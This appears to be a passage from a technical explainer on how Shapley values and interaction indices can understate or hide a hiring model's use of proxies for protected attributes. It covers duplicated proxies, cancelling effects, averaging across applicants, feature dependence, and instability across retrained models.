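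The dividends explain why the copies lose credit to q. With two copies, the pairs {q, copy 1} and {q, copy 2} each have a dividend of 12. This counts the same 12 points twice, so the set of all three features has a dividend of −12 to correct the total. Each dividend is split equally among its features, so each copy gets 6 from its pair and loses 4 to the correction, while q gets 6 from each pair and also loses only 4. Two-thirds of the correction falls on the copies because there are two of them. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove that neither Shapley values nor Faith-Shap can in general distinguish joint effects from redundant information. Here, a q–copy interaction of 6 combines a joint effect of 12 with a correction of −6.

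### Two audits of the same function

Kumar and colleagues derived the two-copy case for any pair of features. They start with features A and B and add a third, C, that always equals B. Under conditional filling, B alone, C alone and both together give the same information, with or without A. Let Δ(A,∅) be what A adds when nothing is known and Δ(A,B) what it adds once B is known. In a random order, A comes first one-third of the time and otherwise follows at least one copy, so

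φ(A) = ⅓·Δ(A,∅) + ⅔·Δ(A,B).

B comes first one-third of the time. In one order out of six, it comes after A but before C. In the remaining half of the orders, C has come before B, so B adds nothing. This gives

φ(B) = φ(C) = ⅓·Δ(B,∅) + ⅙·Δ(B,A).

If C is not a player, all the weights are ½. With q as A and membership as B, A and B then score 6 each. Adding C changes the scores to 8 for A and 2 each for B and C. As Kumar and colleagues point out, B's original score matches neither its new score nor the new total for B and C.

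They then suppose that B is a sensitive feature and C is a non-sensitive one that correlates with it perfectly. If B is race and C is a postcode, an auditor who scores only race and the qualification gives race 6 points and finds an interaction of 12. A colleague who audits the same function for the same applicant but also includes the postcode gives race 2 points and finds an interaction of 6. With a threshold of 3 points for single features, the first auditor would report race and the second would not, although both calculations are correct.

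Under these formulas, adding a copy of B lowers the combined score of B and its copy by one-sixth of the original interaction. With an interaction of 12, the total falls by 2. If race added 6 points whether or not an applicant was qualified, the interaction would be zero and the two copies would receive 3 points each, leaving the total at 6. So the total falls only when the model combines race with another input, which is what the auditor is looking for.

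If the interaction is negative, duplicating a feature instead raises its combined score. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies markets where sellers are paid for data by Shapley value and might register the same data under several names. They found that duplicate registration can increase a seller's total payment if each addition is worth less when more data are already present. A hiring model behaves similarly if it awards 12 points to anyone who is qualified, a group member or both. Under baseline filling, duplicating membership would raise its combined score from 6 to 8.

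Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposed remedy that stops treating the copies equally. If race is known to influence the postcode, the auditor can use only orders in which race comes before the postcode. The postcode then gets 0. Kumar and colleagues say the other scores return to their earlier values, but this does not hold here if the permitted orders have equal weight. Two of the three permitted orders also place race before q, so q still gets 8 and race gets 4. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) use this approach in cancer research, where they assume that genes affect disease stage and not the reverse. An auditor needs similar knowledge of cause and effect to choose the permitted orders.

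### The rules that produce the division

Two of the axioms behind Shapley values require the copies to share credit. Symmetry gives the same score to features that add the same amount to every set of other features, so the copies all get equal scores. Efficiency fixes the total of all scores, so adding a copy cannot raise it. The remaining axioms determine how much q receives.

According to a comparison by Tsai and colleagues, the SII satisfies symmetry and the rule that links interactions to Shapley values. When q is always present, efficiency requires the proxies to share 12 points, and symmetry requires them to share equally, so each q–proxy interaction is 12/m in both cases. The same result holds for any game where the proxies are interchangeable, add nothing without q and add 12 points in total with it.

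The small scores divide the credit correctly. Each copy scores low because the others supply the same information, so the model could do without it. The auditor is misled only if she reads one copy's score as the influence of the information they all share. A per-feature threshold tests each input separately, so every proxy for race can fall below it even when race determines the output. Scoring the proxies as one group recovers the full interaction, as a later section explains.

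Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) reject this division in *Feature Importance*. They consider data with d identical features, where the outcome depends on one of them with coefficient β, and they measure a feature's importance by how much it improves prediction. If each feature has a variance of 1, its Shapley value is β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation distortion". They also question efficiency, since they see no reason why importance should add up across features, particularly when features interact.

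In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) propose a measure that gives each copy of a feature full credit for the information the copies share. If two identical features have coefficients β1 and β2, each receives (β1 + β2)² multiplied by the feature's variance. Duplicates would be less likely to hide a proxy from an auditor who used this measure. However, the scores would no longer sum to the total, a high score would not show that the model needs that particular feature, and the scores would depend on how the auditor converts the correlated features into independent ones. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases.

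### Imperfect proxies

Real proxies don't always match group membership. Suppose the model averages two proxies that each match membership for 90% of applicants and make independent errors. The features again take the values 1 and −1, and q is still unrelated to the proxies. The correlation between the proxies is then 0.64.

Under conditional filling, an auditor who knows that q and p1 are both 1 expects p2 to average 0.64, so v({q,p1}) = 12·(1 + 0.64)/2 = 9.84. The second proxy adds the remaining 2.16. Each proxy is equally likely to come first, so its interaction with q is the average of 9.84 and 2.16. This is 6, the same as for exact copies. The Shapley values are 7.28 for q and 2.36 for each proxy, and the interaction between the proxies is −3.84.

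If the proxies have correlation r, q receives Shapley credit of 6 + 2r, each proxy receives 3 − r, and the interaction between the proxies is −6r. Setting r = 0 gives the baseline results, and r = 1 gives the second row of the table. As r increases, credit moves from the proxies to q, but each proxy's interaction with q does not change.

Baseline filling ignores the correlation, but errors in the proxies still affect each applicant's scores. In the model with 12 proxies and the original coding, a qualified group member with only nine positive proxies has an output of 9, with nine interactions of 1 point and three of 0.

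When proxies differ in quality, symmetry no longer applies, so the credit divides unevenly. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example where the outcome is the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise. A third input, Q, has correlation ρ with Z but no effect of its own. Without Q, Z and W each have a Shapley value of 50% of the variance that the inputs can explain, and their interaction is 100%. With Q added at ρ = 0.9, conditional filling gives 63.5% to W, 23% to Z and 13.5% to Q. W's interaction with Z falls to 59.5%, and its interaction with Q is 40.5%.

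If Z is race and Q is a postcode, adding the postcode to the analysis reduces race's Shapley value by more than half and its interaction score by about two-fifths. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that crediting the proxy is not an error, because Q helps predict the outcome when W is known and Z is not.

### Evidence on correlated features

For single-feature scores, Zhu and Apley (2025) warn in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that conditional Shapley measures can "substantially deflate" the importance of correlated inputs. Suppose a model computes β·x1 and ignores a second input, x2, and the two inputs are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If importance is the variance of a feature's conditional scores across people, x1 has an importance of (1 − ¾ρ²)·β² and x2 has ¼ρ²·β². At ρ = 0.9, x1 keeps only 39% of the importance it would have without x2.

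Zhu and Apley propose a measure that adds up the effects of small changes in an input while staying close to the real data. In their tests, it ranked inputs more reliably than Shapley values when correlations were strong. But like marginal filling, it gives race no credit when race is not an input.

Leave-one-out measures, which compare predictions with and without a feature, can miss shared information entirely. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that removing a feature has little effect when correlated features already contain its information. Van de Wiel and colleagues see this in cancer research, where adding genetic data to clinical variables often improves predictions only slightly. They warn against concluding from this that genes are irrelevant to the disease.

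Shapley values are less extreme than leave-one-out scores because they also count what a feature adds when its substitutes are unknown. *MinShap* (2026) illustrates this with a chain in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and only X3 directly affects the outcome. X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known, so leave-one-out gives both zero. The inputs explain 3 units of variance, and the Shapley values are about 0.33 for X1, 0.83 for X2 and 1.83 for X3.

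Joint effects are also harder to detect. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 settings, including some with pairs of inputs that affected the outcome only through their average. They tested boosted trees and tabular foundation models, which make predictions for a new table without training on it. Using leave-one-out scores, they identified about 94% to 99% of the inputs that mattered for linear and threshold effects, but only 79% to 83% when the outcome depended solely on interactions. These averages combine correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, so correlation alone does not explain the difference.

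Statistical uncertainty makes strongly correlated features even harder to score. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 records, the average estimate for one of them was 4.59, close to the true value of 4.585. But the spread of the estimates was about three times their calculated standard errors, up from 1.8 times with 500 records, so a confidence interval could exclude the true score much more often than it should. The paper recommends giving a group of features one score when their correlations reach about 0.9. An auditor who followed that cut-off would still score the two proxies above separately, because each matches membership 90% of the time and their correlation is only 0.64.

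## How can effects cancel so that a score reads zero?

An interaction score can be zero even when none of the effects behind it is zero, because positive and negative effects can cancel when averaged. The score is an average of joint effects over sets of other features, and auditors often average the scores again over many applicants, so cancellation can happen at either step. When several proxies have effects in the same direction, the model's interaction with group membership instead splits into smaller scores that each stay above zero.

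### A rule that needs two proxies out of three

Suppose a model awards 12 points if at least two of three proxies, such as surname, postcode and school, equal 1. A model could plausibly learn this rule because a single match with the protected group may be a coincidence. Consider an applicant whose three proxies all equal 1. With baseline filling, v(S) is 0 when the auditor knows at most one proxy and 12 when she knows two or three.

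The joint effect of p1 and p2 depends on whether she knows p3. Without p3, neither proxy adds anything by itself and the two together add 12, so the joint effect is +12. With p3, either proxy brings the total to two proxies, so each adds 12 by itself. Both together still add only 12, so the joint effect is 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12. The SII weights the two cases equally, so it is 0. The other two pairs also score 0.

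Each proxy has a Shapley value of 4, because the second proxy to appear in any order receives all 12 points and each proxy is second in a third of the orders. The auditor would get the same three Shapley values of 4 and three interactions of 0 from the additive model 4·p1 + 4·p2 + 4·p3. But the two models score other applicants differently. An applicant with one positive proxy gets 4 points from the additive model and 0 from the two-of-three rule, and an applicant with two gets 8 from the additive model and 12 from the rule.

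Changing one input at a time would not help her either. If she sets any single proxy to 0, the applicant still has the other two and keeps the 12 points. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) give a similar example in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, where a loan applicant is rejected with a low income and a high debt. Correcting only one of these might not reverse the rejection, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that neither mattered.

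*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* uses majority rules like this one to criticise the SII, and reports that every pairwise score is zero regardless of the number of features. Pairwise scores are also zero with other cut-offs. If a model requires at least k of d proxies, the joint effect of a pair is +12 when k − 2 of the other proxies are known, −12 when k − 1 are known, and 0 otherwise. The SII gives the same total weight to each possible number of known other features, so the positive and negative effects cancel for every k from 2 to d − 1.

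Switching to another index helps only sometimes. With pairs as the maximum order, Shapley-Taylor gives the +12 a weight of two-thirds and the −12 a weight of one-third, so each pair scores 4 and each single feature 0. Faith-Shap gives each single feature 4 and each pair 0, the same scores it gives the additive model. Patel and colleagues recommend the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights every set of other features equally. With three features, each pair has two such sets, so the +12 and −12 cancel and the pair again scores 0.

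The auditor can also extend the SII to all three proxies, which gives −24, the dividend of the full set. The three pairs have dividends of 12 each, for a total of 36, and adding the −24 leaves the 12 points that the applicant received. Splitting each dividend equally among the proxies in its set gives each proxy a Shapley value of 0 + 6 + 6 − 8 = 4.

She can find the rule more easily by scoring different applicants. For someone with p1 = p2 = 1 and p3 = 0, the third proxy already equals its reference value, so revealing it changes nothing. The joint effect of p1 and p2 is +12 whether or not p3 is revealed, so the SII is 12. A different filling method can also break the exact cancellation. With marginal filling and three independent proxies that each equal 1 half of the time, every pair scores −1.5 for the applicant whose proxies all equal 1.

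The zeros also disappear if the 12 points require a qualification. Each proxy then has an interaction of 4 with the qualification and −2 with each of the other proxies. An exact zero therefore occurs only with a particular rule and a particular applicant, but partial cancellation can still bring a score below a reporting threshold.

### Effects that need three inputs at once

A pair's score can also be zero because the two features have no joint effect unless the auditor also knows a third. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a parity rule, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs equal 1 and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

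With marginal filling, v(S) is ½ whenever at least one input is missing, because the missing input is equally likely to make the count odd or even. When the auditor knows all three inputs, v(S) is 1 or 0. All single-feature and pair dividends are therefore zero, and the three-way dividend is +½ or −½.

According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, while the SII gives every pair +¼ or −¼. The SII scores are half of the three-way dividend, even though no pair has an effect without the third input. Aghilar and colleagues object to both results because a zero leaves the effect out of the pair scores, and a score of ¼ looks like an ordinary two-way interaction.

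The pairwise zeros depend on the maximum set size chosen for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which an auditor should check. If the maximum is three features, the pairs score zero and the missing ½ appears in the three-way score. If the maximum is two, there is no three-way score to hold the effect, and the pairs score ±1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and ±¼ under Faith-Shap. A developer who computes scores up to order three but passes on only the pairs would give the auditor a table of zeros. The auditor should therefore ask for the three-way scores too, although a model with 20 features has 1,140 sets of three compared with 190 pairs.

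Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as an exact failure for the three-input parity rule, not as an impossibility result for all data. The same problem arises in models whose effects all require at least three features, but other cases need their own analysis. A hiring model is unlikely to follow a pure parity rule. It would more plausibly combine some ordinary effects, which the auditor would notice, with a three-way effect that she would miss if she looked only at pairs.

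The alternative method replaces the single average with several numbers. It measures a feature's gain, which is how much the prediction error falls when that feature is added to those already known. For each feature, it records the gain when nothing else is known, and the smallest and largest gains over all sets of other features. The smallest gain is the feature's unique contribution, which remains whatever other features are known. The gain from the feature alone minus the smallest gain is its redundant contribution, which other features can replace. The largest gain minus the gain from the feature alone is its synergistic contribution, which appears only in combination with other features.

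For the parity rule, the average squared error is ½ until all three inputs are known and 0 afterwards. Each input therefore has unique and redundant contributions of 0 and a synergistic contribution of ½. Aghilar and colleagues trained small neural networks on data from this rule with an irrelevant fourth input added. The usual pair scores stayed small, but the synergistic part distinguished the three active inputs from the irrelevant one.

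The method's version for pairs records the largest positive and largest negative joint effects separately, which solves the two-of-three problem. If the award counts as 1 instead of 12 and matches the recorded outcome, each pair of proxies gets a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, whereas the SII is 0. The method needs a correct outcome for each person, which an auditor may not have. But she can apply the same idea directly to the model's outputs and report that the joint effect of p1 and p2 ranges from −12 to +12.

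An extreme score depends on a single set. The auditor can miss that set if she samples only some of them, and one badly estimated set can determine the result. Aghilar and colleagues note that incomplete sampling can overstate the unique contribution, because the sample may leave out the least favourable set.

Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, divide inequality between people in a related way. Their method uses recorded outcomes and attributes, so it doesn't need to query a model. Under the parity rule, people grouped by any one or two of the inputs have the same average outcome, and differences appear only when all three define the groups, so all the inequality is synergistic.

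Even a nonzero score can hide what the model does. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that users cannot tell from a negative interaction whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. Suppose one hiring model gives 12 points to anyone who is qualified or a group member, and another gives 12 points only to qualified non-members. For a qualified member with baseline filling, the interaction is −12 in both models. In the first, either feature is enough to earn the points, while in the second, membership removes the points that the qualification would otherwise earn. The Shapley value of membership distinguishes the models here because it is +6 in the first and −6 in the second.

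### Averages over people

Auditors often summarise a feature's scores across a whole dataset. The model f = 12·a·q − 6·a shows what a signed average can conceal. Suppose that half of the applicants are group members, half are qualified, and the two are unrelated. Each of the four kinds of applicant then makes up a quarter of the data. Marginal filling gives these scores:

| Applicant | Output | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of q | Interaction |
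|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified member | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Unqualified member | −6 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −3 |
| Qualified non-member | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Unqualified non-member | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The interaction is 3 points in size for every applicant, but its signed average is zero. When applicants are divided by race, the average is still (3 − 3)/2 = 0 for both members and non-members. Dividing them by qualification also gives zero for each group. The pattern appears only when applicants are divided by both attributes at once.

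These zeros do not depend on the model, so the auditor could have known the signed averages without querying it. With marginal filling and independent features, v(S) averages to the mean output M for every set S. The average interaction of two features is therefore M − M − M + M = 0. The same holds with conditional filling, even if the features are correlated. Race's scores in the postcode model averaged to zero for the same reason.

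Baseline filling does not have this property. With a reference of 0, the interaction is 12 for the qualified member and 0 for the other three applicants, so its signed average is 3.

Averaging the absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it discards their direction and makes random error look like influence. If the true interaction is zero for everyone and sampling errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average absolute score will be about 0.8 points. An auditor who uses absolute values needs to estimate the error before treating a small average as evidence of an interaction.

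She can also count how often a score is positive and how often it is negative, as Li and Zhang do in their study of neural networks. For each set of features, they take the inputs where the set's dividend exceeds a small fraction of the largest dividend, then compute the share of those inputs where the dividend has its more common sign. The share is 1 if the effect always has the same direction and 0.5 if it is positive and negative equally often. The interaction in the table has a share of 0.5.

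In Li and Zhang's networks, the average share was usually above 0.8, so most sizeable dividends pushed the output in a consistent direction. This suggests that effects do not usually cancel completely across people. But Li and Zhang counted signs only among inputs of the same category, such as images of the digit three, and their datasets did not concern protected attributes. An auditor who pools accepted and rejected applicants could find more mixed signs. The share also fell when they added incorrect labels or noise to the training data.

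### Proxies with opposite signs

Cancellation can also occur between features. Suppose the model is f = 10·p1 − 10·p2 and an applicant's proxies both equal 1. With baseline filling, p1 has a Shapley value of 10 and p2 has −10. Their interaction is 0 because the model is additive, and the output is also 0. Whether the model treats the two groups differently depends on how the proxies are distributed, as three possible populations show. In each, half of the applicants are group members.

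| Population | Average output, members | Average output, non-members | Gap | Applicants with a non-zero output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 are always equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| p1 is 1 for 90% of members and 10% of non-members; p2 is 1 for half of each group and unrelated to p1 | 4 | −4 | 8 | 50% |
| p1 and p2 are each 1 for 90% of members and 10% of non-members, with independent errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% |

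In the first population, the effects cancel. Every applicant gets 0, so the output carries no information about race or anything else. An auditor who reported the score of 10 for p1 as evidence of unequal treatment would be mistaken. But a finding of no unequal treatment would hold only as long as the proxies agree. If the employer later updates one of them and not the other, some outputs will change by 10 points.

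In the second population, members average 10·0.9 − 10·0.5 = 4 points and non-members average 10·0.1 − 10·0.5 = −4. Only p1 differs between the groups, so p2 cannot offset its effect. But the applicant with p1 = p2 = 1 has the same output and the same baseline scores as in the first population. A group score that adds the two proxies' scores would also be zero for that applicant.

In the third population, both proxies track the group, and their effects offset each other exactly. Among both members and non-members, 9% get 10 points, 9% get −10, and the rest get 0. The output is therefore independent of race, even though it varies from person to person. If the auditor persuaded the employer to delete p2 as a suspicious proxy, the model would become 10·p1 and produce a gap of 8 points between the groups.

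She needs each applicant's group, or an estimate of it, to distinguish the populations. Averaging the outputs by group shows whether there is a gap, and averaging the proxies' scores by group shows how much each proxy contributes to it. In the second population, the baseline score of p1 averages 9 for members and 1 for non-members, while that of p2 averages −5 for both. In the third, p1 again averages 9 and 1, but p2 averages −9 and −1. The first proxy therefore adds 8 points to the gap and the second subtracts 8, so their contributions cancel even though the model uses both.

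Conditional filling with race as an extra player also detects the gap. For a member with p1 = p2 = 1, race scores 2 points in the second population and 0 in the other two. But the method does not distinguish a model with two offsetting proxies from one with none, so the averages by group are still useful when race scores zero.

### Interaction and correlation that offset each other

Under conditional filling, redundancy in the data can cancel a joint effect in the model. In the earlier model f = 12·q·a, suppose half of the applicants are group members, and two-thirds of members and one-third of non-members are qualified. For a qualified member, v(∅) = 4, because a third of all applicants are qualified members. Given either qualification or membership, the probability of the other is two-thirds, so v({q}) = v({a}) = 8. With both known, v({q,a}) = 12, so the interaction score is 12 − 8 − 8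 + 4 = 0.

The conditional interaction for a qualified member is 12 − 8 − 8 + 4 = 0. Each feature appears to add 4 points regardless of the other, although the model gives no points unless an applicant has both. Comparing methods exposes the cancellation, since baseline filling would give an interaction of 12 and marginal filling 4. Scoring other applicants also exposes it, since the conditional interaction is −4 for a qualified non-member and for an unqualified member, and +4 for an unqualified non-member.

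Joint and separate effects also offset each other in practice. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* reports that, in a model of Boston house prices, most influential pairs had interactions opposite in sign to their separate effects. It suggests that this happened because the features were correlated. Enouen and Liu proved that the scores alone cannot, in general, distinguish joint effects from redundancy.

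In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) use an additional model to separate the effects of interactions between features from those of dependencies. They define the value of a set of features as the variance in an outcome that those features can explain, so their scores describe a whole population, not one applicant. The cooperative impact of two features is the variance they explain together minus the sum of what each explains alone. It can be zero because the features don't cooperate, or because the effects of interaction and dependence cancel.

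To find out which, König and colleagues first fit the best model that adds a function of one feature to a function of the other. Whatever this additive model leaves unexplained by comparison with the full model is the pure interaction. Its variance, the interaction surplus, is never negative. The remaining part of the cooperative impact comes from dependence between the features:

cooperative impact = interaction surplus − dependence

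The dependence term has two components. The first measures how much of each feature's additive effect the other feature could predict, and it is never negative. The second is twice the covariance of the two additive effects, which is negative if the features tend to push the outcome in opposite directions.

The main example compares two datasets. In the first, the outcome is X1 + X2, and the two features are independent with equal variance. In the second, the features have a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome also includes √6·X1·X2. In both datasets, each feature alone explains 50% of the variance and the two together explain 100%. Every value a Shapley calculation uses is therefore the same, and no index based on those values can tell the datasets apart. The decomposition can distinguish them because its cooperative terms are all zero in the first dataset but not in the second. There, an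 interaction surplus of 0.26 of the variance is cancelled by a dependence of 0.26, made up of 0.07 from mutual predictability and 0.19 from covariance.

Dependence between features can also make one of them look useless on its own. König and colleagues imagine an exam where doing the homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of attendees did the homework, compared with three-quarters of non-attendees. Both groups gain 3 points on average, so attendance alone doesn't help predict the score, even though it adds 2 points for every student who attends.

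The same numbers could describe a hiring model that gives 4 points for a qualification and 2 for group membership, when a quarter of members and three-quarters of non-members are qualified. The two groups' average scores would be equal, so a test of average outcomes would show no association with membership, even though every member gets a 2-point bonus. The model uses the protected attribute directly, and the bonus offsets a difference in qualifications. Whether this is objectionable is a legal and moral question that can't be settled from the scores.

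König and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on about 6,500 wines. Residual sugar explained little about quality by itself, but it was among the features whose removal reduced accuracy most. Sugar and density rise together and have opposite effects on quality, so each hides the other's effect unless the model has both. Citric acidity, by contrast, was one of the best single predictors, but removing it made little difference because other features, chiefly volatile acidity, carried much of the same information.

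König and colleagues designed the method to study relationships in data, but an auditor can apply it to a deployed model by using the model's outputs as the outcome. For the postcode model 12·p, race alone explains a variance of 23.04, the postcode alone explains 36, and both together also explain 36. The cooperative impact is therefore −23.04, which matches the interaction between race and postcode from the squared version of cohort Shapley. The interaction surplus is 0 because the model uses only the postcode, so the whole negative score comes from the dependence between race and postcode.

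If the additive model misses part of a feature's separate effect, the method counts that part as interaction. König and colleagues fitted their models with ten-fold cross-validation and scored them on held-out data, which guards against overfitting but not against an additive model that is too simple. Comparing two groups of features takes only three extra model fits, however many features each group contains, so an auditor can repeat the comparison with a more flexible additive model and see whether the interaction surplus shrinks.

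## Do the scores survive retraining the model or recoding its features?

Credit in the interaction scores can shift between a protected attribute and its proxies even when nobody has decided to treat applicants differently. Developers regularly retrain their models, and they choose how to represent each input, for example whether to enter age in years or in bands. Retraining the model or recoding an input can change the scores. An auditor who compares this year's scores with last year's therefore needs to know how much of the difference these changes alone would produce.

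### How a random seed picks a proxy

Suppose two proxies, p1 and p2, always agree. A training program can then fit the employer's past decisions equally well with 12·q·p1 or 12·q·p2. Most programs take some random steps, such as choosing the records for each tree, so the random seed can determine which proxy the model uses. Both models give every real applicant the same output. But for an applicant with q = p1 = p2 = 1, baseline filling gives the q–p1 interaction 12 points under the first model and 0 under the second, and the reverse for q–p2.

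If the proxies are exact copies and the features take the values 1 and −1, conditional filling gives both interactions 6 points in either model, as in the earlier table. If the proxies are imperfect, conditional filling reduces the change from retraining but doesn't remove it. At the earlier correlation of 0.64, the model 12·q·p1 gives q an interaction of 8.16 points with p1 and 3.84 with p2. Retraining the model to use p2 instead swaps the two scores.

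*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) explains how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of those before it. When two features are correlated, the one the program picks first accounts for the information they share, and the other can add only what is left. In the paper's idealised calculation, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation, or 5.3 times as many at ρ = 0.9. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula predicts the size of the effect poorly. Random forests train their trees independently, which evens out most of the first feature's advantage.

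### Why no single ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score. A stable ranking stays the same every time the model is retrained, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties.

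Suppose surname scores higher than postcode in one trained model and lower in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. That order contradicts the scores from one model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The paper's proof is about rankings of single features, but the argument works for any score, including the q–p1 and q–p2 interactions above.

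This result nearly restates its premise, since no single order can match two models that order the features differently. It is harder to determine how often real models differ in this way.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The central theorem assumes only that two models with opposite orders exist. Many other results depend on some of 16 axioms, including the idealised split counts and the assumption that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. In tests on real data, the ratio of score to splits varied by 35% to 66% of its average. Lean confirms that the theorems follow from the axioms, but it cannot check whether trained models satisfy those axioms.

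### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different seeds and compared the average absolute Shapley values of pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). They found 52 unstable datasets (68%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

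They call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is 10%. But the test can also overcount unstable pairs. According to their power analysis, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent. Larger datasets have more pairs, so part of the jump from 35% to 93% may come from the counting rule.

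In data on breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2%. Some of this variation came from the test data. When the test records changed along with the seed, 37% of all pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when the records stayed fixed.

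The credit examples vary just as widely. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection from at least one of 25 retrained models. In real data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs of features was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. An auditor therefore cannot infer instability from correlation alone.

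### What the coin flip applies to

Caraker and colleagues also derive a theorem about fairness audits where a proxy for a protected attribute, such as postcode, is correlated with an unprotected feature, such as income. If the two features are similarly important, the theorem implies that an audit of one trained model has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy, so audits of two separately trained models would disagree about half the time.

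The probability is one half only when the two features are equally important on average. Let Δ be the average gap between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. By the paper's own formula, a model reverses the average order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% at Δ = 0 but 16% at Δ = σ, which the theorem's condition still allows.

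The randomness arises during training, so an auditor who computes exact scores twice for the same deployed model gets the same scores both times. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Their warning that such audits are "provably unreliable under collinearity" therefore applies to claims about a training method or the next version of a model, and it gives an employer no grounds to dismiss a finding about the model that rejected an applicant.

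Some conclusions hold even across retrained models. In the example with two exact copies, an auditor who used baseline filling and a threshold of 2 points would find an interaction of 12 whichever proxy the model used. The proxy she named would depend on the model, but she would always report that the model combined the qualification with a proxy for group membership.

Retraining matters more if she can only study a copy that she trained on the original model's answers. Depending on its seed, the copy may use proxy p2 when the original uses proxy p1. To prevent this, she should train the copy on some queries in which the two proxies disagree, because the original's answers to those queries show which proxy it uses.

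### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains several models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. Equally important features then get nearly equal scores, which the analyst reports as a tie. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced changes in feature order from 18.7% to 3.7%.

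The number of models needed depends on how close the two features' scores are. If the gap between the scores averages Δ and has standard deviation σ across models, its average over M models has variance σ²/M. Keeping changes of order below 5% therefore takes about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models. For the two tumour measurements, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which means about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still changed order 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but the researchers trained only 50, so every average used the same ones. A procedure that needs fewer models starts with five and trains more only for pairs whose order is still in doubt. The researchers estimate that it would need about 12 models per dataset on average.

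They decide which pairs are doubtful by dividing the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, to get Z. They treat a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96, and say that its order then changes at most about 2.5% of the time. This contradicts their own formula, which gives a rate of Φ(−Z/√M) for a single model, or 35% when Z is 1.96 and M is 25 models. A pair that passes the test has a reasonably clear order on average, but any one model may well reverse it.

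The paper also dismisses conditional filling as a solution too quickly. It proves that features with equal causal effects and symmetric causal positions can still change order, which agrees with the swap between 8.16 and 3.84 above. However, its experiment used the "interventional" mode of a common software package, which corresponds to marginal filling. Two simulations in the paper also give conflicting results about when the order stops changing. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' effects, the order changes in 48% of cases in one simulation and in none in the other.

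Averaging scores across retrained models can also hide proxies from an auditor. Suppose each model uses just one of 12 interchangeable proxies. Every model then has one interaction of 12 points, which she would notice. But if the models use each proxy equally often, each proxy's interaction averages 1 point, which is below her threshold. She should add the proxies' interactions within each model before averaging across models. Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a total for each group of correlated features.

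The average also covers models that mostly go unused, while a rejected applicant was scored by only one of them. An outside auditor usually cannot retrain the employer's model, so she would have to ask the employer for interaction scores from several seeds and report them alongside those of the deployed model.

### Several columns for one variable

Recoding can divide credit even when a variable has no proxies. Many models cannot take a category such as "Asian" directly as input, so developers use one-hot encoding. Each category gets its own column, which is 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. The columns are redundant because you can work out any one of them from the others.

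In the running example, one-hot encoding would replace a with two columns, m for members and n for non-members. Three formulas then give every real applicant the same output as 12·q·a. The table shows the baseline scores for a qualified member, with an unqualified non-member (q = 0, m = 0, n = 1) as the reference.

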